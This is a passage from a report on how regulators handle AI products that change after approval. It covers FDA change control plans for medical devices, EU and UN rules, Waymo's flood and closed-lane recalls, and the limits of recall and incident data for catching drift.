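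Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using data from 130,000 critical-care admissions at two American health systems. They assumed that doctors acted on a model's predictions of death, then retrained the model on the records those actions had changed. With sensitivity (the share of true cases the model flags) held at 90%, specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag) fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. When they simultaneously introduced a second model, to predict kidney injury, each reduced the other's effective accuracy. The simulation shows how two products that a regulator approved separately could interfere with each other through patients' records, even with no connection between their software, but it cannot show how often this happens in real hospitals.

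### A locked model with a changing risk

As Gerke and colleagues report, the FDA calls an algorithm locked if a given input always produces the same output and use does not alter it. That sounds reassuring, but what a result means also depends on who the patients are. The share of positive results that are right is

(sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose that a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity starts out in a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease. Doctors then begin to use it for general screening, where 2% do. For every 1,000 patients:

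| | Specialist clinic (20% have the disease) | General screening (2% have it) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 180 | 18 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 180 of 260 (69%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The device responds to each patient exactly as it did before. Yet a doctor who learned at the clinic that a positive result usually means disease would be wrong about five out of six positive results in general screening, and might send healthy people for biopsies. The device does miss fewer cases there, because fewer people are ill. In practice, sensitivity may also fall, because patients in general screening often have milder disease, which is harder to detect.

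In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the version it evaluated or also an algorithm that can "learn and adapt to new conditions" (quoted in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, 2025). They argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misleads regulators, because a locked model's risk can change even though its parameters can't. They concluded that regulators should concentrate on monitoring how both types perform.

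The argument is right about risk, but the distinction between locked and adaptive devices still matters for evidence. Suppose 50 hospitals use the same locked device on 300 patients each and nobody comes to harm. By the rule of three, the results from all 15,000 patients rule out a harm rate above 0.02%, provided the hospitals are similar. If each hospital's copy has instead learned from its own patients, there are 50 different devices. The results from one hospital's 300 patients rule out only rates above 1% for its own copy, and they are little evidence about the other 49. An adaptive model might serve each hospital better, but that would be much harder to show.

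Adelard takes the strictest view, in its work for Britain's nuclear regulator. The makers of a component that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Adelard would therefore limit continued learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the component might do. Examples are a component that adjusts settings within a range where every combination is safe, and a robot confined to an area where it cannot cause a hazard.

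Adelard considers locked models vulnerable to change too. It expects drift to affect them more than conventional software, because a trained model usually performs best on the inputs that were most common in its training data. A large change, such as a new way of running the plant, can cause drift, but so can a slowly deteriorating sensor. Training on a narrow range of conditions may make a model more accurate at first, but a wider range may help it cope with later changes.

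### How a predetermined change control plan works

American device makers normally have to send the FDA a new application before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces this option to a 2019 FDA proposal. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022.

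FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan should contain. The agency issued the current version in August 2025, and it keeps the same three parts. An invented device that marks small growths, called nodules, on lung scans can illustrate them:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, such as retraining the model on more scans or accepting images from a second make of scanner. It states whether people or software will carry out the change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
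2. **Modification protocol.** The maker describes how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test scans away from the developers. It also explains how it will tell users about the update and monitor the device afterwards.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately. It then considers how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.

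FDA staff review the plan with the rest of the application. If they cannot resolve its weaknesses with the maker, they may authorise the device without the plan. Once a plan is in force, the maker runs the tests itself and keeps the records. If a change fails and the maker cannot resolve the cause, the maker must not release it. If the change passes, hospitals may receive a new model that no regulator has examined.

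A plan cannot change a device's intended use, so the maker of the nodule detector could not use one to add heart disease diagnosis. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. The FDA will consider plans in which software updates the model automatically, but it suggests that makers set boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency first.

If a maker compared each version only with the one before, small losses could add up over many updates, as they can over successive approvals. The FDA therefore asks makers to compare an update with both the original device and the latest version. Similarly, competitors that seek approval by comparison with an existing device must use the version the FDA cleared, without later changes made under the device's plan. They can use the changed version only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

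Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has gone through this process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to the device's model under the plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The updated model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and to check that the new version was not worse for particular groups of patients. These conditions address how well the model classifies scans, but they would not reveal whether doctors had begun to check its answers less carefully since the first version.

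### Who uses the plans

Few makers of AI-based devices have adopted the plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-based devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. They found that makers with different levels of experience could obtain plans, and concluded that a barrier other than inexperience, not yet identified, must be holding companies back.

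Other researchers report different totals. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves at most 12 for 2024, whereas the first paper found 15. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 radiology devices from 2025 total 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years.

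The researchers must therefore have counted different things. The radiology review suggests one reason: the FDA's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34. If specialists cannot agree on which devices have a plan, a hospital buyer will struggle to find out whether the model it is about to install may later change. All three counts still show that most AI-based devices have no plan, and radiology accounts for most of those that do.

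Public information about what the plans contain is also patchy. Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes for 90% of the devices with plans, a protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Where makers had said how they would notify users, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, and 33% would show a notice in the software itself, which a busy radiologist is more likely to see than a change in the manual.

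The radiology review scored the plans' documentation against eight points from the FDA's guidance and found that it met five on average. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining. The full plans may include both, but they are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a maker has promised to act when its device deteriorates, or at what point.

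### European and international rules

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes fixed in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, but changes do not count as substantial if the maker defined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. A maker could describe a future change by writing "the model may improve with new data" or by listing tests with numerical limits, but only the list gives an assessor something to check. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so an update could count as substantial under one law but not the other. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the United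 States leaves such decisions to an agency for each sector, while the AI Act covers continued learning in high-risk products generally.

Under UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many other countries apply to road vehicles, authorities certify the carmaker's system for managing updates for up to three years, rather than approving a list of future updates. For each update, the carmaker must record which approved systems it affects and identify how the updated system depends on others. If the update would affect the vehicle's type approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing it. The United States does not apply this regulation, so Waymo faced no such check on the release behind its school bus incidents.

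Certifying a process suits a product with frequent updates, and searching for dependencies addresses the right problem. But the carmaker does the searching and can report only the dependencies it finds. A list of affected systems is also of little use for an end-to-end model, because it would include every system after each retraining.

The EU's Machinery Regulation prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes made while the machine is learning, if they could create a hazard. It also requires an outside assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, but it does not explain exactly what "self-evolving" means. Everybody agrees that the term covers a component that keeps learning in the factory. They disagree about whether it covers a component that learned only during development, such as a locked camera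 model that slows a robot arm when people come near.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the phrase covers both because the regulation concerns behaviour that comes from training, whenever the training took place. Intertek would gain customers from this broad reading, but its argument has merit. Much of the difficulty in assessing trained models, such as gaps between tested inputs, exists before a product leaves the factory. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, because a model with fixed parameters does not evolve. It would exempt the maker of the locked camera model from this requirement, although the rest of the regulation would still apply.

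Most machines with AI use locked models, so the answer determines whether outside assessment is usually required. The Commission may be able to settle the question, since according to KAN it will set the safety requirements for AI in machinery through a delegated act, a detailed law made under powers granted by the main law. Babic's argument suggests that neither reading is ideal. Regulators would do better to ask how much a component's risk can change than when its training ended.

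### Changes that pass separately and fail together

The main objection to approving changes in advance is that a maker can list the changes it foresees but not all the ways they will interact. The nodule detector's plan, for example, allows a second make of scanner and retraining to find smaller nodules. The second scanner produces images with tiny specks of noise. The original model ignores them because it marks only larger shapes, so the scanner change passes. The retrained model finds small nodules correctly on images from the first scanner, so the retraining passes too. But when a hospital uses the retrained model with the second scanner, the model marks the specks as nodules, and healthy patients return for more scans.

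As with a product's features, the number of possible combinations of changes grows quickly. A plan with three optional changes allows seven altered versions of the device, and a plan with ten allows 1,023. Retraining adds further versions, because the result can depend on the order of the training data. This is one good reason for the FDA to want short lists of changes.

The maker's best defence is to test the whole device after every change. The FDA asks for this, including tests of the planned changes in combination and of any hardware the software controls. In the example, testing the retrained model on images from both scanners would expose the problem. Adelard says makers may also have to repeat the hazard analysis if testing reveals new errors.

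One limit of retesting is that a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. If a maker tests 20 inadequate updates on the same scans, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the new version with the old one on sealed cases not used in development. Assessors should not know which version produced each result.

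A test of the device is also limited because it leaves out the people who use it. Gerke and colleagues describe a dilemma for regulators, who can either largely ignore human and organisational effects each time a maker updates a product or require new studies with users. Such studies would add cost and delay, and might discourage makers from releasing useful updates.

Staged release covers some of what laboratory tests leave out. The maker installs the update in a few hospitals, where doctors use it on real patients with their usual equipment and habits, and checks the results before extending it to others. But a small trial cannot expose a problem that depends on scale. Suppose an update makes each hospital refer two more patients a day to a regional specialist centre. In a trial at two hospitals, the centre receives four extra patients a day and copes. When all 50 hospitals have the update,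 it receives 100 extra a day, and urgent cases wait behind the rest. The queue for Waymo's remote assistants in San Francisco formed for the same reason, because requests that caused no trouble in small numbers came from many cars at once.

If something goes wrong, the maker can return to the previous version. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for a rollback before release, to avoid disputes about them afterwards. They suggest that a narrow, low-risk change may need only a blind comparison and a monitored release, while a broad change that is hard to reverse needs a study in the setting where people will use it. Matching the evidence to the harm that a mistake could do is more practical than treating all updates alike.

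Rollback works only after somebody has noticed the problem, and the faulty Waymo release was in wide use for about two months. The old version may also no longer fit its surroundings. If the hospital has sold its old scanner, the original nodule detector will have to read images from the new one. A rollback also does not restore a doctor's skills or remove records that the faulty version has influenced. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a vehicle to return to its earlier software or a safe state if an update fails to install, but that requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly and then behaves badly.

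These measures answer much of the objection for small, well-defined changes, such as adding a scanner that closely resembles the old one. They work less well for repeated retraining, because the tests have to cover more possible differences each time. A plan is most useful when the maker can specify in advance what will change and what must stay the same.

### Generative AI and changes by a supplier

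Makers of generative AI devices, which produce text or other content in response to open-ended requests, may be unable to say either. They often build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. The FDA asked for comments on these devices in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not binding and does not propose new rules.

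Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the FDA's concern that a device can start to behave differently when a supplier updates the foundation model, even if the device's maker has changed nothing. The FDA is considering a range of controls, from a record in the maker's own files, through predetermined change control plans, to official permission before a change takes effect. It also suggests a voluntary file in which suppliers could give it confidential information about their models. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the file could include a supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Notice would help, but a device maker also needs time to test the new model and a way to keep using the old one until the tests are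 complete.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, proposes running a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes. These tests cost little to run and should catch large changes. Small changes are harder to detect because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a device gets 10 of 500 test questions wrong on an average night, and an update by the supplier raises that average to 15. If errors occur independently, an unchanged device would still get 15 or more wrong on about one night in 12. The maker would need several nights' results, or many more questions, to distinguish the update's effect from chance.

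Clinicians cannot mark all the answers, so developers increasingly use AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of software that writes up a doctor's notes and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In tests of eight designs, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed, although they were good at spotting added or altered facts. If the developer keeps whichever version the judge scores highest, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve. The judge can change as well. In an audit of three commercial note-writing products, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%, so anyone who saw only the totals might have concluded that the products had become much worse.

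The FDA suggests three forms of monitoring: repeating the original tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. It also asks whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty at approval. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a gap in the existing quality management rules. They require a maker to verify a device again after release when the maker changes its design, but a generative device may change continuously, or drift without any distinct change, so nothing would prompt a new test. Lenz suggests that the FDA may need to update these rules, and that change control plans could help.

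The FDA's discussion paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The agency has received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. Generative devices can also cross these boundaries in use. Arnold & Porter notes the FDA's example of a chatbot that begins with general information and gradually starts telling the patient what to do. Its behaviour can therefore change within a single conversation, without an update, retraining or any other event that a change control plan would cover.

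## How well does oversight after approval catch what was missed?

Tests and approval miss some dangerous behaviour, so regulators also depend on finding and correcting it once a product is in use. Somebody has to detect an event, report it, recognise that it is part of a pattern, find the cause, supply a remedy and check that the remedy worked. In the United States, different people control these steps for road vehicles and for medical devices:

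| Step | Road vehicles | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mainly the company, from its cars' recordings, but also police, passengers and bystanders | Mainly doctors and other hospital staff |
| Reporting | The company, which must report certain crashes to NHTSA | The maker and the hospital, which must report deaths and serious injuries |
| Recognising a pattern | The company and NHTSA's investigators | The maker and FDA analysts |
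| Diagnosis | The company | The maker, often with data from hospitals |
| Remedy | The company, usually through a recall, which NHTSA can order | The maker, though hospitals may have to install it |
| Checking the remedy | The company, and NHTSA if it opens a recall query | The maker, with FDA oversight |

If each of the six steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 53%). A robotaxi company has an advantage because it owns its cars, so it can collect their recordings, change their software and keep them off certain roads without asking anyone. The maker of a medical device has to rely on hospitals to notice errors and install updates.

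### What crash reports reveal

NHTSA learns about crashes of automated vehicles mainly through its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021 and is now seeking to extend. The order requires companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars, and of cars whose driver assistance controls both steering and speed. Companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian.

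The order works quickly when somebody is hurt. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, and the agency opened an investigation at once, without waiting for a second crash. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the question for investigators is whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

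Reports can also expose a pattern of minor crashes. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, a smaller self-driving company, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Some of its cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, and some had hit stationary objects, although every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Only one crash is known to have injured anyone. Avride replied that it was having fewer incidents per mile. The company recalled 223 vehicles in August, 15 weeks after the investigation began, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

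The order's biggest gap is dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as blocking an ambulance. A news report, not a crash report, prompted NHTSA's investigation of Waymo and school buses. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said self-driving companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)). Much of the evidence for such a pattern has to come from the cities and fire crews whose vehicles could not get past.

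Crash counts are also hard to interpret. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so a company with 50 crashes may be safer than one with five. NHTSA warns that companies sometimes reported a driverless system as driver assistance, or the reverse, and is still working with them to correct the reports.

Companies can also keep parts of a report from the public. Tesla, for example, redacted its reports on the two fatal crashes in which its cars stopped in freeway traffic, so reporters at the website Electrek had to match the reports to the crashes using other details. According to Popa, they published the match at the end of August 2026, ten months after the crashes. NHTSA receives the full reports and could have recognised a pattern sooner. But if its investigators miss a connection, outsiders are unlikely to find it.

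### Driving into standing water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" on faster roads. The sensors had worked, at least in part. The mistake was in the software's response to an uncertain reading, because slowing down is reasonable for a puddle but not for a flood.

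Waymo restricted its cars the same day, changing their maps and tightening its weather rules to keep them away from fast roads at places and times with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain and left changes to the driving software for later. Four days after the event, the company's safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles capable of driving without a person.

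This was a fast response to a single event, but the restriction works only where somebody can predict a flood. If a water main burst on a dry day, the software would still have to make the same decision. Waymo said it was developing a final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

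The letter also required eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Under recall rules, these reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the repair. This matters for a faulty airbag, because many owners never take their cars in to have it fixed. Waymo applied its interim measure to every car in one day, so a 100% completion rate does not show whether the cars still drive into water.

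NHTSA's deadline for recall reports also starts late. A company has five working days to report a defect, counted from when it determines that the defect exists. Waymo met this deadline in the flood case by filing on 1 May. When a company needs weeks of meetings to decide whether several events amount to a defect, its report can come long after the first event, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

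### Entering closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The company tried to correct this in April, in June and again in November 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
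| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software again |
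| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, without a final remedy |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to the summer. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs for planned closures. In the Bay Area, they drove through gaps between cones. Waymo attributed this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. For example, a car trying to avoid slow traffic might move into the empty lane behind the cones because the software treated it as safer. In that case, as with the school buses, two sensible aims conflicted and the software gave priority to the wrong one.

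The June update changed that ranking, improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The recall came 58 days after the first event in Phoenix, but by then the company had voluntarily limited freeway driving twice.

The accounts of the November recall count incidents only from 1 October, so they do not show whether the June software worked during the summer. The 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered a closure. This appears to be the three-car incident that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) placed on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles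 from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November. If that date is right, the incident came before the update and is not evidence against the update, but most accounts fit 9 November.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The article reports that nobody was hurt in any of the closed-lane events.

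California could act without proving a defect because Waymo needs a state permit. The DMV added a restriction to the permit on 11 November, two days after the Burlingame incident, and announced it on 17 November. A spokesman cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction covers testing as well as passenger trips and will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo will therefore have to collect much of its evidence in simulators, on closed tracks or in other states.

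The ban applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips in all its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as Waymo's second halt of the year in California. The company told Paoletto (2026) that it was using the pause to "evaluate our performance" (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of that month, Waymo was still working on the remedy and its cars remained off the freeways.

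On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall about people directing traffic by hand. One of its cars had followed an officer's directions at a junction, which were correct when given, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view and the car was involved in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

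### How long it takes to check a fix

A company that updates its software wants to know whether the problem has gone. Eight incidents in the 37 days to 6 November is about one every four and a half days. By the rule of three, and assuming the same amount of freeway driving, two weeks without an incident would be reasonable evidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen by 90% would take about four and a half months without an incident.

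Even that is optimistic, because the incidents came in clusters. Of the 13 entries into closed lanes in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven entries in one night may be little more informative than one. The relevant measure is how many different closures the new software has handled correctly, so a month without incidents would be poor evidence if there were few roadworks.

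Waymo's successive corrections suggest that engineers learn most about how the last incidents happened, such as through missed signs on a ramp or gaps between cones. They can correct those problems well and still leave other ways for a car to enter a closed lane. A regulator checking a remedy should therefore ask whether the company has tested its cars' general ability to stay out of closed lanes, in situations that differ from those in the recall report.

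### Recalls and injury reports for medical devices

Device makers must report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if repeated. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the maker, while individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The agency publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

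*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI-based devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that testing before approval missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

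The 890 devices without a recall are harder to interpret because some work well, some have few users, and some may have faults that nobody has noticed. A maker that checks its products carefully may also recall them more often than a careless one. Recall figures therefore give a minimum number of faulty devices, but they don't show which devices are safer.

The same weakness is more extreme in injury reports. Babic and colleagues examined MAUDE in a 2025 paper and found fewer than 1,000 reports for AI-based devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for nearly all of those reports, probably because their errors were the easiest for users to see or their makers reported most thoroughly, rather than because they caused almost all the harm.

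*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) covers 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. About 16% described harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the cases. Only 7% of the reports concerned how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. This supports the view that dangerous errors often arise from the interaction between the device and its users, where a report form designed for malfunctions is least useful.

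A surgical case shows how little a reader can conclude from such reports. In early 2026, Reuters reported on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021. It received at least 100 afterwards, including reports of at least ten injured patients. According to some of these reports, the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place inside a patient's head. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused the injuries.

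A rise from eight reports to 100 should prompt an investigation, but it does not prove that the AI was at fault. If surgeons used the system in ten times as many operations after 2021, the same risk per operation would produce about 80 reports. The FDA's database does not record how many operations went well, and a report may concern a surgeon's mistake, a badly attached sensor or the software. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need logs from each operation and a count of all operations with and without the AI functions.

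### Why a gradual loss of accuracy stays hidden

A system that displays an instrument in the wrong place may alarm the surgeon at once, but Harvey (2026) notes in *Sharp focus* that a diagnostic model can slowly become less accurate for months without anyone noticing.

Suppose a hospital sees 50 patients with cancer each year and uses a device that finds 90% of cancers on scans. The device misses about five a year. Then the hospital buys a new scanner and the device finds only 80%, so it misses about ten. Each missed cancer looks like an error expected from an imperfect device rather than a malfunction that somebody should report. A doctor may discover the cancer a year later, when the patient returns with symptoms, and may never learn what the device had marked on the old scan.

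Careful counting would not help much at one hospital. Suppose its staff raise an alarm if the device misses ten or more of the 50 cancers in a year. They would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if the device had not changed, but they would detect the decline only about 56% of the time. Across 100 such hospitals, the same decline would increase missed cancers from about 500 to 1,000 a year, and a single month of pooled data would make it obvious.

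Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the FDA has commissioned a national system for monitoring AI devices in American hospitals from ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology. More than 1,600 AI devices now have FDA authorisation. ECRI would pool and analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on open dashboards. It will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so a full year of results from all of them is unlikely before 2028.

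Such a system would address the main weakness of voluntary reports, because it would also record cases where the device worked. Hospitals would still have to confirm which patients had the disease, and that often takes months. Hospitals that volunteer may have better equipment and more staff to watch their software than others. If drift is worst at small hospitals, a network of large ones could miss it.

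### Counting near misses instead of injuries

Injuries and deaths are lagging indicators, meaning they measure danger after it has done harm. Leading indicators, such as near misses, broken traffic rules and doctors rejecting a device's advice, are more common and tend to come before harm. A rise in these events can reveal a problem in time to prevent an injury.

Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, with one near miss every 20,000 miles and one injury every ten million. That makes 100 near misses a week and one injury every five weeks. If an update doubles the danger, near misses rise to about 200 in the first week, too large a rise to be chance. The change takes much longer to show in the injury count. Over 50 weeks, the update would raise the expected number of injuries from ten to 20. An analyst who raised the alarm at 16 or more injuries would have about an 84% chance of detecting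 the change in that time.

Closed-lane entries and illegal passes of school buses are leading indicators in this sense, since Waymo reported no injuries from either. Outsiders can also see them. In Austin, a school district's bus cameras supplied much of the evidence. Since July 2026, police in California, who previously had no driver to ticket, have been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

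NHTSA is considering something similar at the federal level. A planned rule on the performance of automated driving systems, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would identify "metrics to predict and to track safety outcomes" and repeatable tests of how the cars behave. The agency is still asking for public comment. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, whereas federal standards have so far focused on equipment.

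Leading indicators can also mislead. Drivers override a system less often when it improves, but also when they stop paying attention. Doctors who trust a device too much reject its advice less often, so the hospital's figures look better as the risk grows. A company that knows a regulator will judge it by near misses may define them narrowly. California has long required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a human driver took over, but the totals have been a poor basis for comparison because companies test on different roads and differ on when a driver should intervene.

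An indicator also has to be connected to the harm it is supposed to predict. Sudden braking is easy to count, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child has done the right thing. Someone must also have chosen to count the relevant event. Before December 2025, a count of hard braking and lane departures would not have shown that a blackout could overwhelm Waymo's remote assistants. The length of the assistants' queue would have shown it, though only in the last hour.

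### European and British duties

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a monitoring plan throughout each system's life. Where relevant, the plan must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which is an unusually direct requirement to look for emergent behaviour. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or ten days if someone has died. An incident can count if it led to serious harm "directly or indirectly", so the duty can apply even when nothing malfunctioned.

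Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, civil aircraft or machinery, so these duties cover only some embedded systems. High-risk duties for medical devices start in August 2028. For these devices, the Act will require incident reports only about breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

An older rule in EU device law may therefore be more useful for devices. It requires makers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents, even if none of them would need reporting individually. This can reveal a pattern before a serious incident occurs. But missed diagnoses don't count towards the increase unless someone records them as incidents, so a gradual loss of accuracy can escape this rule too.

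Britain has shortened its deadline for makers to report serious incidents with medical devices from 30 days to 15. According to Yesil, British draft guidance would also limit five AI tools for prostate cancer imaging to a two-year trial in the National Health Service instead of full adoption. Such a trial allows the tools to be used, requires evidence to be collected, and sets a date for the health service to decide again. Harvey sees conditional authorisation as a general trend in Britain, the EU and the United States, and says it will benefit patients only if somebody enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

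The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for continuing checks on how authorised self-driving vehicles perform, and lets the authorities suspend an authorisation. It also creates inspectors who will investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. The inspectors could fill a gap that exists in the American system, where the company usually diagnoses the problem and the regulator has to judge whether to believe it. How well they do this will depend on their access to recordings and on whether they employ people who understand the software.

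### Do fast fixes make late detection acceptable?

Some engineers and companies argue that regulators should worry less about what approval misses, because software is easy to correct. The argument is a good one. Within a day, Waymo was keeping its whole fleet away from likely floods, and no public authority could correct the habits of 3,791 human drivers that fast.

Installation, however, is only the last part of the delay. The harm that a fault does before its correction is roughly

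harm = rate of harm × distance driven per week × (weeks to notice + weeks to diagnose + weeks to install)

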